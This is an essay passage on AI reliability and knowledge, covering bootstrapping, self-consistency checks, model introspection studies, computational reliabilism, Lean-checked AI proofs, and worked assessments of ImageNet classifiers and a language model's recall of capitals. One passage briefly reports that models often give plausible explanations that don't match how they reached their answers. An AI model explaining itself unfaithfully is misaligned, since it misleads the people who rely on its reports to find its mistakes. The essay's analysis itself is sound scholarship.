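If a system needs some idea of its own reliability, it might try to check itself. Jonathan Vogel described the danger in 2000 with the case of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. The gauge is in fact reliable, but as Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, explains, she has no justification for thinking that it is or that it isn't. She reasons as follows:

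1. The gauge reads "full". (She sees this.)
2. The tank is full. (She trusts the gauge.)
3. So the gauge is right this time.
4. It has been right every time she has looked, so it is reliable.

Each step uses a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to count her conclusion as justified. Yet she has learned nothing about the gauge. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem affects every theory on which a source can justify a belief before the believer has reason to trust it. Theories that require such a reason in advance seem to lead to widespread scepticism, because people would need a reason to trust their senses before using them.

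A more limited remedy is to ban "no-lose" investigations, which could never count against the hypothesis they are meant to test. Roxanne can't discover a mismatch between the gauge and the tank, because the gauge is her only source about the tank. She could discover one if she measured the fuel with a dipstick. Jonathan Weisberg proposed a different ban, on what he called epistemic feedback, which occurs when a conclusion is more probable given someone's intermediate conclusions than given the premises they started from. Roxanne's beliefs about the tank seem to support the gauge's reliability, but the readings she got them from don't support it.

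Reliabilists can defend such a ban in their own terms. Suppose half of all fuel gauges are broken and stuck at "full". Roxanne's method would approve every gauge, working or broken, so it would be right only half the time. Each step may be reliable in her car, but checking a gauge against its own readings is an unreliable way to find out whether it works.

### When asking again carries information

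A language model that checks its answer by running the same question again resembles Roxanne. If the developer sets it to always choose the most probable next piece of text, it will normally repeat the answer, so the repetition is not evidence that the answer is correct. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is little better, because the earlier answer is part of the input and can influence the reply.

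Sampling in fresh conversations is different, because the answers can disagree. Roxanne would have a reason for doubt if her gauge swung from full to empty while the car was parked. In the same way, a model that gives four birthdays for one person must be wrong at least three times. Suppose that a model's first answer is right on 70 per cent of a set of questions. When it is right, five samples all agree 90 per cent of the time, and when it is wrong they all agree 20 per cent of the time. Then:

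| Five samples | Chance that the first answer is right |
|---|---|
| All agree | 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.06) ≈ 91% |
| Do not all agree | 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.24) ≈ 23% |

The information comes from the gap between 90 and 20 per cent. If the model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and the gap disappears for such questions. Someone also has to measure the two percentages by checking answers against an independent source. Without that check, a model that concluded it was reliable because its answers agreed with each other would be bootstrapping again.

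*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups a model's sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary, so "Rome" and "It's Rome" count as one answer. The method detects answers that the model makes up differently each time, but it isn't designed to catch errors that the model makes consistently.

### What language models can tell about their own knowledge

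In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models can judge their own answers. They had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. The model's judgements improved when it first saw several other answers it had produced. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each training question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 examples labelled as known and 10 labelled as not known. The predictions partly generalised to new kinds of question but were poorly calibrated on them.

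*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found features inside Gemma models that respond to whether the model recognises a film, city, song or sports player. Artificially strengthening these features could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't. So the features help control whether the model answers, which a probe alone could not have shown.

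A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found features that favour declining to answer by default, and other features that respond to familiar names and suppress the first group. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers attributed this to the familiar name suppressing the tendency to decline, even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. A person makes a similar mistake when they recognise a face and confidently give it the wrong name.

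A model can also have knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge of a fact by how often the right answer scored higher. It compared scores from the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe on its internal states. Across three open models, the internal scores showed on average 40 per cent more knowledge, in relative terms. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe had to be trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so it may use information that the model can't. Like Chuck's throwing stars, a fact that a model can hardly ever retrieve does little to defeat its wrong answer.

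Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. A report was therefore good evidence that a thought had been injected, but the absence of a report was only weak evidence that none had. Noticing an injected thought is also a different ability from noticing that one's answer about a mayor is out of date.

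Models are better at reporting how sure they are. The best ones in Smolin and Wilder's 2026 experiments could state their own degrees of belief fairly well, but an accurate report of a model's confidence doesn't show that the confidence is justified.

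## Deciding whether a person may rely on the output

A hospital's fracture detector labels an X-ray "fracture", and the doctor on duty believes it. Whether the doctor knows that the bone is broken is a separate question from whether the detector knows it. A thermometer knows nothing, but someone who reads a good one can know the temperature. And a doctor who would believe any detector, working or broken, may not gain knowledge even from one that knows the bone is broken.

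The process behind the doctor's belief runs through the X-ray machine, the network, the screen and the doctor's reading of the label. The doctor can't inspect most of it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if the person doesn't know, at the time, all of its epistemically relevant elements. He contrasted such processes with a mathematical proof, which a mathematician can go through step by step. In 2004 he concluded that because people use computers for their speed, they must stop insisting on transparency in computational science and find something to replace it.

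### Indicators outside the algorithm

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, proposed a replacement called computational reliabilism. On this view, a belief that results from a reliable computational process is justified, even if nobody can follow the computation. This is Goldman's theory applied to computers, except that users should also be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. Durán and Formanek listed four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, tests of robustness, the system's record of success and failure, and expert knowledge.

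They were writing about simulations. Durán later extended the theory to machine learning, and Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, briefly apply them to medical systems such as a fracture detector. In more detail, the application might look like this:

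| Type of indicator | What it covers | Examples for a fracture detector |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance of the algorithm | How engineers build and maintain the system, how accurate it is and how it fails | Accuracy at new hospitals; stable results after a software update |
| Computer-based scientific practice | How well the system puts the concepts and theories of its field into effect | A sound medical definition of "fracture" behind the labels; a balance of missed fractures and false alarms that doctors accept |
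| Social construction of reliability | How different communities test, debate and accept or reject the system | Clinical trials; reports of errors; criticism from doctors outside the company |

None of these guarantees reliability, and their relative importance depends on the use. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán thinks technical performance alone can badly mislead, and discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, including 730 of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's AUC was 0.954, so it nearly always scored a photograph from the "criminal" group above one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had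 originally found some real difference between the two groups of photographs. Durán still denies that the network was reliable, because it was not based on any theory or concept of criminality.

This verdict is awkward for a theory that measures reliability by success. If the network could pick out criminals that well wherever people used it, a reliabilist would have to call it reliable, whatever its makers understood about crime. The verdict makes more sense if the indicators are evidence about the success rate and not part of what reliability is. Without any plausible link between faces and crime, we have good reason to expect the network to do worse on new photographs, as the COVID networks did. Also, about 39 per cent of the people in the original photographs were "criminals". Criminals would be much rarer in an ordinary crowd, so a far larger share of the network's "criminal" labels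 would be wrong.

Humphreys later objected that an error can be too infrequent to affect the success rate and still be so serious that people should stop calling the system reliable. Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4 but failed on this flight when converting a 64-bit number to 16 bits.

Durán replies that one should run the program again under similar conditions. If the same grave error doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck, and the program can still be considered reliable. If it does recur, it is almost certainly systematic, and some indicator must have been inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, the NarxCare system wrongly flagged a woman as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were under her name, and nobody had checked whether it could distinguish pets' prescriptions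 from their owners'. But the test doesn't help much with a trained classifier, which normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so all its grave errors would count as systematic, however rare they were. It seems simpler to say that a disaster leaves the success rate nearly unchanged and gives people a reason to demand a higher one.

### The user and the stakes

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) make the required rate depend on the stakes, and they also take the user into account. They work with a rescue robot that helps police explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a newcomer may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore contribute to a reliable process in one person and an unreliable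 one in another.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 such readings are right, but only 20 of the 100 that the robot gives in front of mirrors are. A new officer who believes all 1,000 readings will have true beliefs 90 per cent of the time. An officer who has learned to ignore the readings near mirrors believes only the other 900, of which 880, or about 98 per cent, are right. If the threshold for justification is 95 per cent, only the trained officer's beliefs meet it, although both officers use the same robot.

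Schmidt and Blatt discuss the stakes using a well-known example about a bank. On a Friday a man sees a long queue at his bank, remembers that it opens on Saturdays, and drives home. If the worst that could happen is a small fine, people tend to say he knows it will be open tomorrow. If a mistake would be disastrous, many say he doesn't know and ought to check. Philosophers who reject this conclusion say he knows equally well in both cases, and the stakes affect only what he should do. This dispute changes little for someone deciding whether to rely on the robot, since both sides would tell an officer to get more evidence before entering a room that may be radioactive.

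Schmidt and Blatt also hold that responsible users need reasons of their own for trusting a system. Most police officers can't assess its software, so they need independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers need a "construction model" from the developers that lists the main components, the important design choices and the problems the developers foresee. They should also examine the users' training. The robot's radiation map, for example, currently detects radiation only from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated room.

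A strict externalist would say that an officer can know where the radiation is without any such reasons, as long as the whole process is reliable. That may be true, but to decide well she would still need evidence that the process is reliable, as would Norman the clairvoyant.

Smart, James and colleagues at Google (2020) raise a further objection in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. They accept that reliability can justify believing an output nobody can explain. An expert bird-watcher can't fully explain how she recognises a pink-spotted flycatcher either. But they deny that reliability makes it morally right to act on the output. Their example is COMPAS, a program whose scores for the risk of reoffending influence how long people stay in prison. A prisoner should be able to contest the score and hold someone accountable for it, and an accurate program doesn't by itself make either possible.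 They therefore want a "wrapper" of human procedures around such systems.

A reliabilist can accept all of this, because reliabilism was never a theory about when to keep someone in prison. Smart and colleagues support their case by saying that a prisoner can't give the model new information about extenuating circumstances, but this argument is out of date because a language model can read a letter of appeal. It still can't take responsibility for the decision as a judge can. Appeals also uncover errors, a benefit that Smart and colleagues don't stress, so a system that people can contest may become more reliable.

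### A doctor and a detector together

A patient usually relies on a doctor who has consulted the detector, so the process to assess includes both. Ferrario and colleagues extend computational reliabilism to such teams. A patient, manager or regulator is justified in accepting the team's answer if the way the two work together is reliable for that task. One indicator is complementarity, which a team achieves on a set of cases when

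team's error < the smaller of the doctor's error and the detector's error.

If the doctor alone is wrong in 12 per cent of cases, the detector alone in 8 per cent and the team in 6 per cent, each is correcting some of the other's mistakes. The team achieves complementarity because it is wrong less often than either member alone. But a team that is wrong in 40 per cent of cases also achieves complementarity if each member alone is wrong in 45 per cent, and nobody should rely on that team. A team can also be reliable without complementarity, since no doctor could improve on a perfect detector. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat complementarity as evidence of reliability, but as neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

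Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which teams often beat people working alone, but on average did not outperform the better of their two members, and did worse at prediction tasks. A doctor's presence therefore doesn't by itself make the detector's answers safer to believe, and a hospital should measure how the doctor and detector perform together.

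### An instrument or a witness

The philosopher Eamon Duede thinks that whether people need to understand how a network works depends on what they do with its output. Some other philosophers think outside evidence can never replace that understanding. Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They then identified the three measurements that most affected its predictions and used them to formulate a conjecture. It didn't matter that nobody understood the network, because it only suggested where to look, and mathematicians would still have to prove the conjecture without relying on it. Duede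 thinks opacity does matter when a doctor accepts the label "fracture", because the doctor treats the output as the finding itself.

What could justify relying on a network in that way? Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a good test score isn't enough, because networks with equal scores can behave very differently in use, and because rare cases may be more common in the world than in the test. Duede then compares networks with three more familiar things that scientists rely on:

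- A Geiger counter works by a physical law. When radiation passes through the gas in its tube, an electric charge forms.
- A simulation follows mathematical principles that scientists know and can justify.
- An expert has reasons for a claim, which other experts can examine.

A trained network runs on physical hardware, but no law of nature ensures that it labels a bone correctly. Nobody knows what general principles its weights implement, and it can't give its reasons for others to evaluate. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but that philosophers need a new account of what justifies them.

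Duede's own history of the telescope suggests that the gap may be smaller. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't understand how their lenses magnified, but they could justifiably rely on them after testing where the lenses worked. Careful tests might also justify relying on a network whose weights no longer change. But the network's limits are much harder to find, because it can fail on a picture that looks ordinary to a person.

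Users of a language model might also take a machine's word for something. When scientists accept an expert's claim, they may presume, unless they have reason for doubt, that the expert is honest and has followed good practice. The expert in turn owes them evidence and can be at fault for a careless claim. Users might be entitled to a similar presumption about a language model if it can testify. Otherwise, it is closer to an instrument, and they need evidence of its reliability from their own experience or from the people who tested it. Some philosophers deny that models can testify, arguing that models don't intend to communicate.

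For a reliabilist, a language model's success rate matters whether its answers count as testimony or as instrument readings, much as Goldberg thinks a hearer's justification depends on the speaker's reliability. The classification mainly affects whether users may trust the model by default and who is responsible for a mistake. Even if its answers count as testimony, users would be rash to trust an untested model by default, because it can produce fluent answers so easily. But a language model, unlike a Geiger counter, can offer an argument, and a user can check whether the argument is good even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

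### Google DeepMind's conditions

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a March paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, leave open whether AI systems have justified beliefs. They define an epistemic AI agent by what it does: it pursues goals such as finding things out without continuous human input, and its actions affect what other people come to know. They set three conditions for trusting one:

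- **Demonstrable competence.** The agent should meet agreed standards in each field, tell facts from opinion and speculation, check its sources and keep up with change. If it learns that there is a new pope, it should update its other beliefs about the Catholic Church.
- **Falsifiability.** It should give an honest account of its evidence, its tools and its reasoning, and state what would show its conclusion to be wrong.
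- **Epistemically virtuous behaviour.** It should avoid false statements, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its views when the evidence changes.

Only competence comes close to what a reliabilist requires. A fracture detector that doesn't explain its outputs can still be reliable. The other two conditions matter more for an agent that works for hours on its own, because people then need a way to find its mistakes. They help only if the agent's explanations are faithful, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models often give plausible explanations that don't match how they reached their answers.

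They also expect that if agents come to know more than people do in some field, testers who can't mark the answers will have to judge the reasoning instead, for example by whether it is consistent and testable. Consistent reasoning can still be wrong, so in most fields this would be weaker evidence than a measured success rate. Mathematics is an exception because a program can check every step.

### Who knew the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem?

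On 6 November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

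*f(x)* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃.

Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while the influence of bit 3 is 0.01. If a polynomial has degree *d* and its values have variance *v*, the conjecture implies that some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v/d*, however many bits there are. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

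Before the proof, Aaronson believed the conjecture and was right, but nobody knew it was true. Mathematicians had proved special cases, and an attempted general proof that Aaronson wrote about in 2019 had turned out to be wrong.

PSI's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Lean takes a theorem and a proof in a formal language and checks every step against fixed logical rules. Most of the reliability comes from this check. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is valid, and a checker accepts every valid proof and one in a million of the others. Out of a million attempts, it would accept 1,000 valid proofs and about one invalid one. About 99.9 per cent of the accepted proofs would then be valid, compared with 0.1 per cent of the model's attempts. So if PSI's system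 knew the theorem at this stage, the knowledge belonged to the model and Lean together. Whether the system knew it depends on whether it had anything that counts as a belief.

Once Lean had accepted the proof and someone had checked the formal statement, the people at PSI could know that the theorem was true without following the proof. Lean can establish that the proof supports the statement as written, but not that the statement matches what Aaronson and Ambainis meant. In Duede's terms, the opaque model made the discovery and Lean, whose rules are known, supplied the justification, so nobody needed to understand how the model had found the proof.

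Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, then read the full proof and wrote an exposition of it. They know the theorem is true because they followed the argument. People are more likely than Lean to miss a slip in a long proof, but they can explain why a theorem is true and notice when one is badly stated.

When Aaronson wrote the blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (8 November 2026), he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it. Duede describes a physicist in a similar position, who accepts a theorem on a mathematician's authority. Aaronson had the Lean check as well as the experts' word, and the two together are better evidence than either alone because they tend to miss different kinds of error.

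Other people drew false conclusions from the same result. One computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speed-up, and Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured that this kind did not exist. As with the robot's door, a person can read a correct output and still come to believe something false.

Experts may not always be able to follow what a machine produces. Aaronson (2026) reports in a post of 20 November, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and would take more than 200 days to read at one line a second without a break. Humphreys had used proofs as his example of something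 that people can survey, but nobody could survey this one in that form.

The philosopher John Hardwig held that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. If that means someone who has followed the proof, nobody will know that the Riemann hypothesis is true until a person understands this proof or finds a shorter one. A reliabilist can say that people already know it, because Lean is reliable and they can read the statement it checked, even if they don't yet understand why it is true.

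## Three complete assessments: a person, an image classifier and a language model

A trained person and an image classifier both correctly label a photograph of a suspension bridge. A language model correctly answers that the capital of Norway is Oslo and that the capital of the Ilocos Region in the Philippines is San Fernando. Published tests allow each of these answers to be assessed using the seven steps. The assessments use a reliability threshold of 93 per cent for justification, though nothing in reliabilism favours that figure over 90 or 95.

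### The test that people and networks shared

An ImageNet classifier assigns each picture one of 1,000 labels. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures by closely following the original procedure. Every network did worse on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested whether people, too, would find the new pictures harder. Their five participants, A to E, were all members of the research team. A, B and C first spent three months reviewing every label that 72 networks had given to 40,683 pictures. They accepted any correct label, because about 18 per cent of the original pictures had more than one. A photograph of a desk, for example, may also show a monitor and a mug.

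After a six-month break, all five trained on 3,000 other pictures from the original set. They practised on difficult groups such as terriers, with immediate feedback, and wrote a guide with entries for 431 labels. Each then labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new pictures, shuffled together, and could consult the guide and 100 sample pictures per label. The table gives their accuracy and that of three networks, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Because of rounding, some falls in accuracy differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two scores shown.

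| | Original pictures (%) | New pictures (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9 (90.0 to 93.5) | 91.1 (89.6 to 93.2) | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 (93.1 to 96.0) | 93.9 (92.6 to 95.6) | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 (94.9 to 97.3) | 96.7 (95.9 to 98.1) | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 (94.3 to 96.9) | 94.8 (93.7 to 96.4) | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 (96.0 to 98.2) | 96.5 (95.6 to 97.9) | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 (81.8 to 86.4) | 75.7 (73.2 to 78.7) | 8.4 |
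| AdvProp | 93.6 (91.9 to 95.0) | 88.3 (86.5 to 90.6) | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 (94.0 to 96.7) | 89.6 (87.9 to 91.8) | 5.9 |

Under the usual scoring, which accepts only one label per picture, the networks' accuracy fell 11 to 14 points on the new pictures. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that much of this fall came from the scoring rule. More of the new pictures show several things, so the rule marks more correct answers as wrong. The smaller falls in the table fit this explanation, but even when Shankar and colleagues accepted every correct label, the networks lost 5 to 8 points, while the people lost less than one.

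### Person E

E is a better subject than A, B or C, who had seen the test pictures during the review. E also had the best score on the original pictures, and picking the best of five people tends to inflate the result. But D, who hadn't seen the pictures either, also scored above 93 per cent on both sets. A scored below 93 per cent on both, so the verdict on E doesn't extend to people in general.

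The candidate belief is that the photograph shows a suspension bridge. The test required a label for every picture, so some of E's labels may have been guesses. But someone who clearly sees a bridge normally believes that it is one. The belief's history includes a lifetime of seeing bridges, the training, and whatever E read in the guide.

The process type is labelling a picture with no time limit and with the guide and sample pictures at hand. The participants spent a median of 26 seconds on a picture and up to 40 minutes on the hardest. Someone who saw each picture for only half a second would be using a different process, so these figures wouldn't apply.

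This assessment uses all the new pictures as its range, and E was right on 96.5 per cent of them. On new pictures of objects alone, E was right 97.0 per cent of the time. The 1,000 original pictures included 118 dogs, one for each breed on the list, and E's scores with and without them imply that E got only about 86 per cent of the dogs right, compared with about 92 per cent for FixRes. If E had believed that a dog was a Tibetan terrier, a judge who counted only dogs would have said that the belief wasn't justified.

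Blind luck can be ignored, since a random guess would be right once in 1,000 times. But a person who has narrowed a dog down to two breeds and then guesses will be right half the time, so lucky successes are a real possibility for dogs. They are much less likely for a bridge, because E would almost certainly have noticed if the photograph had shown a pier.

E could also tell when to be careful, and nothing about the bridge gave E a reason for doubt. People took longer over difficult pictures. On pictures that took them a median of a minute or less, E was 99.5 per cent accurate for the original set and 98.6 per cent for the new one.

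### FixRes on the same photograph

FixRes was the most accurate network in the comparison. The label it gives a picture is what we would assess as its belief, if it has beliefs. Its training included a billion pictures from Instagram as well as ImageNet, whose labels are not always reliable. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 pictures of the original test set and found that about 12 per cent of the old labels were wrong, including "pier" for a suspension bridge.

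Networks seem to learn such mistakes. Volkov and colleagues also tested EVA-02, a stronger network than FixRes. EVA-02 scored 91.3 per cent by the old labels and 91.4 by the corrected ones. About 4,150 pictures had a wrong label but showed something else on the list. The published scores imply that EVA-02 gave the same wrong label to at least a third of these, although it hadn't trained on them. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) includes another suspension bridge, which EVA-02 called a pier. That could be an ordinary confusion between two similar things, but one would also expect it if the training labels mixed them up.

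The process type is simple because FixRes does the same calculation on every picture. If the range is the new pictures, its reliability is 89.6 per cent and the upper end of the interval is 91.8, so the label isn't justified at a threshold of 93.

Testing for luck means changing the photograph to see whether FixRes responds to the bridge or to the water under it. Shankar and colleagues didn't test this, but a experiment by Volkov and colleagues offers a hint. When they cropped pictures so that each contained exactly one labelled object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4 to 77.8 per cent. In tighter crops, many of them of small objects, it fell to 58.0 per cent. The fall shows that a correct label often depends on more than the object. It doesn't prove that the network relies on shortcuts of the kind that the horse classifier used, because small objects are hard for anyone to recognise without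 their surroundings, and nobody tested people on the crops. To find out what FixRes responds to in this photograph, a tester could replace the water and keep the bridge, then remove the bridge and keep the water.

Any defeater for FixRes's label has to come from outside FixRes. A person would be a good source, because people and networks mostly fail on different pictures. All 72 networks got the same 27 pictures wrong, including ones of a cup and a nail, while all five people got the same 10 wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Only two pictures were in both groups.

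Later networks have done better on the original set. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best had passed 97 per cent when the scoring accepted several labels, which is about E's level. Nearly half of the answers marked as mistakes were in fact correct, though 40 per cent were obviously wrong to human reviewers. Volkov and colleagues' score of 91.4 for EVA-02 is lower partly because they used a different set of corrected labels. GPT-5.4, a general language model that accepts pictures, scored 77.6 by those labels. But where the old label was wrong and the picture showed just one listed thing, GPT-5.4 was right 46 per cent of the time and EVA-02 36 per cent. None of these results compares newer networks with people on the new pictures, so they can't show whether the gap has closed.

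### Oslo and San Fernando

The two questions about capitals have the same form, but Norway is more familiar than the Ilocos Region. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the capital of Norway as an example of the easiest of seven levels of obscurity. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) takes the question about the capital of the Ilocos Region from a public question set.

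Li found that models gave wrong answers to fewer than 1 per cent of questions about capitals, but to 37 to 47 per cent of questions about the year a place or institution was founded. The best models got 22 to 28 per cent right at the hardest level, which includes a question about which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Scores are lower at that level partly because Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six models could answer them.

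Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoided this problem by measuring familiarity with page views. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models without letting them search. They asked four questions about each fact, two in the order of the original text and two in reverse, and sampled eight answers to each question. A model counts as knowing a fact if most of its gradable answers to each question are right. For Oslo, the model would have to name the capital of Norway and also name the country whose capital is Oslo. Knowing a fact in this sense is also a sensible candidate for a belief, since it is a lasting pattern and not a single reply.

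Calderon and colleagues also gave each model the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer. They counted the fact as encoded, or stored, if the model could then supply the answer. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini-3-Pro. "Thinking" is text that a model produces before it answers.

| Gemini-3-Pro | Most viewed fifth of pages | Least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
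| Encoded facts known without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts known with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

So the model had stored nearly all the obscure facts but often couldn't produce them on request. This is partly because Norway and Oslo occur together in far more text than Ilocos and San Fernando do. Models can also struggle to recall a fact about a famous subject if few texts state it. For prominent places and institutions, Li found that models recalled names 73 per cent of the time but founding or opening years only 47 per cent. Size helps mainly with common facts, at least in small models. In *LMEnt*, larger models were better at facts whose subject and answer had occurred together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better at rarer ones.

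The process type has to specify whether the model thinks first, since this makes a difference of 11 points for familiar facts and 20 for obscure ones. Thinking first doesn't help every model. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints one answer that correctly gives the capital of Greece as Athens, and another that gives Thessaloniki after long reasoning. Wording may matter less. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and natural phrasings 104 times and found no significant effect. But in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions, so a judge shouldn't assume that wording has no effect on any model.

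Suppose Gemini-3-Pro thinks before it answers, and take facts of similar familiarity as the range. A judge can't tell beforehand whether a fact is encoded, so the rate should cover all the facts in each fifth:

- familiar facts: 0.995 × 0.959 ≈ 95.4 per cent
- obscure facts: 0.945 × 0.834 ≈ 78.8 per cent

With about 430 independent facts in each fifth, the intervals would be roughly 93.4 to 97.4 percent and 75 to 83 percent. The answer about Oslo passes, and the one about San Fernando fails. Both rates probably underestimate how often the model passes a single question, because a fact counts only if the model passes all four.

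A different way of asking can nearly remove the effect of familiarity on accuracy. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured GPT-5.4 on 200 subjects at each of three levels of popularity. Recall, the share of the facts that the model covered, rose from 24 per cent for the least popular subjects to 39 per cent for the most popular. Precision, the share of its statements that were correct, rose only from 76 to 79 per cent. For DeepSeek V3.2, both measures improved with popularity.

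Could the model have got San Fernando right by luck? Many towns in the Philippines and elsewhere have that name, so it would be a plausible guess. Where a test offers fixed options, there is a standard correction for guessing:

k = (accuracy − c) ÷ (1 − c),

where *c* is the success rate of a random guess and *k* estimates the share of facts that the model really has. *CLADE* (2026) applies it to a very small model that chose the right disease for a drug 25.1 per cent of the time from five options. The result is about 6.4 per cent, so roughly three in four of its correct answers were lucky. An open question about a capital has no fixed *c*. Calderon and colleagues offer other evidence, which is that in models trained to think, thinking rescued 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that a model had failed to recall, but only 5 to 20 per cent of those it hadn't encoded. Most of these successes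 therefore seem to depend on something stored. To check San Fernando itself, a tester could run the passage test, reverse the question, and ask for the capitals of neighbouring regions.

There are no defeaters for Oslo. With San Fernando, the obscurity of the subject is a reason for caution, and models differ greatly in how they respond to such reasons. Li looked at questions from the three hardest levels that models failed to answer correctly. Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer to 89 to 97 per cent of them instead of declining, while Anthropic's Claude models did so for 11 per cent on average.

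### The verdicts

The table takes the new pictures as the range for E and FixRes, and assumes that labels and answers can be beliefs.

| | E: bridge | FixRes: bridge | Gemini: Oslo | Gemini: San Fernando |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reliabilism (93%) | Knows | Doesn't know | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Sensitivity | Knows | Unclear until someone removes the bridge | Depends on when the capital is supposed to have moved | Depends on the same thing |
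| Safety | Knows | Probably doesn't know | Knows | Probably doesn't know |
| Ability theories | Knows | Knows if the bridge itself explains the label | Knows, if relying on other people's writing is no bar | Knows if it recalled the name, not if it guessed |
| Internalism | Knows | Doesn't know | Disputed | Disputed |

E counts as knowing under every theory. E saw the bridge, would have noticed if it had been something else, and could explain the label by pointing to the towers and cables.

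Reliabilism and ability theories can disagree about the San Fernando answer because of the choice of range. A reliabilist counts the model's failures on other obscure facts against this answer. An ability theorist asks why this answer was right, and if the model recalled it, those failures matter much less. The disagreement would shrink if the judge accepted an obscure answer only after the model had also passed the reverse question and the questions about neighbouring regions. That process would be different and probably more reliable, and it might reach 93 per cent.

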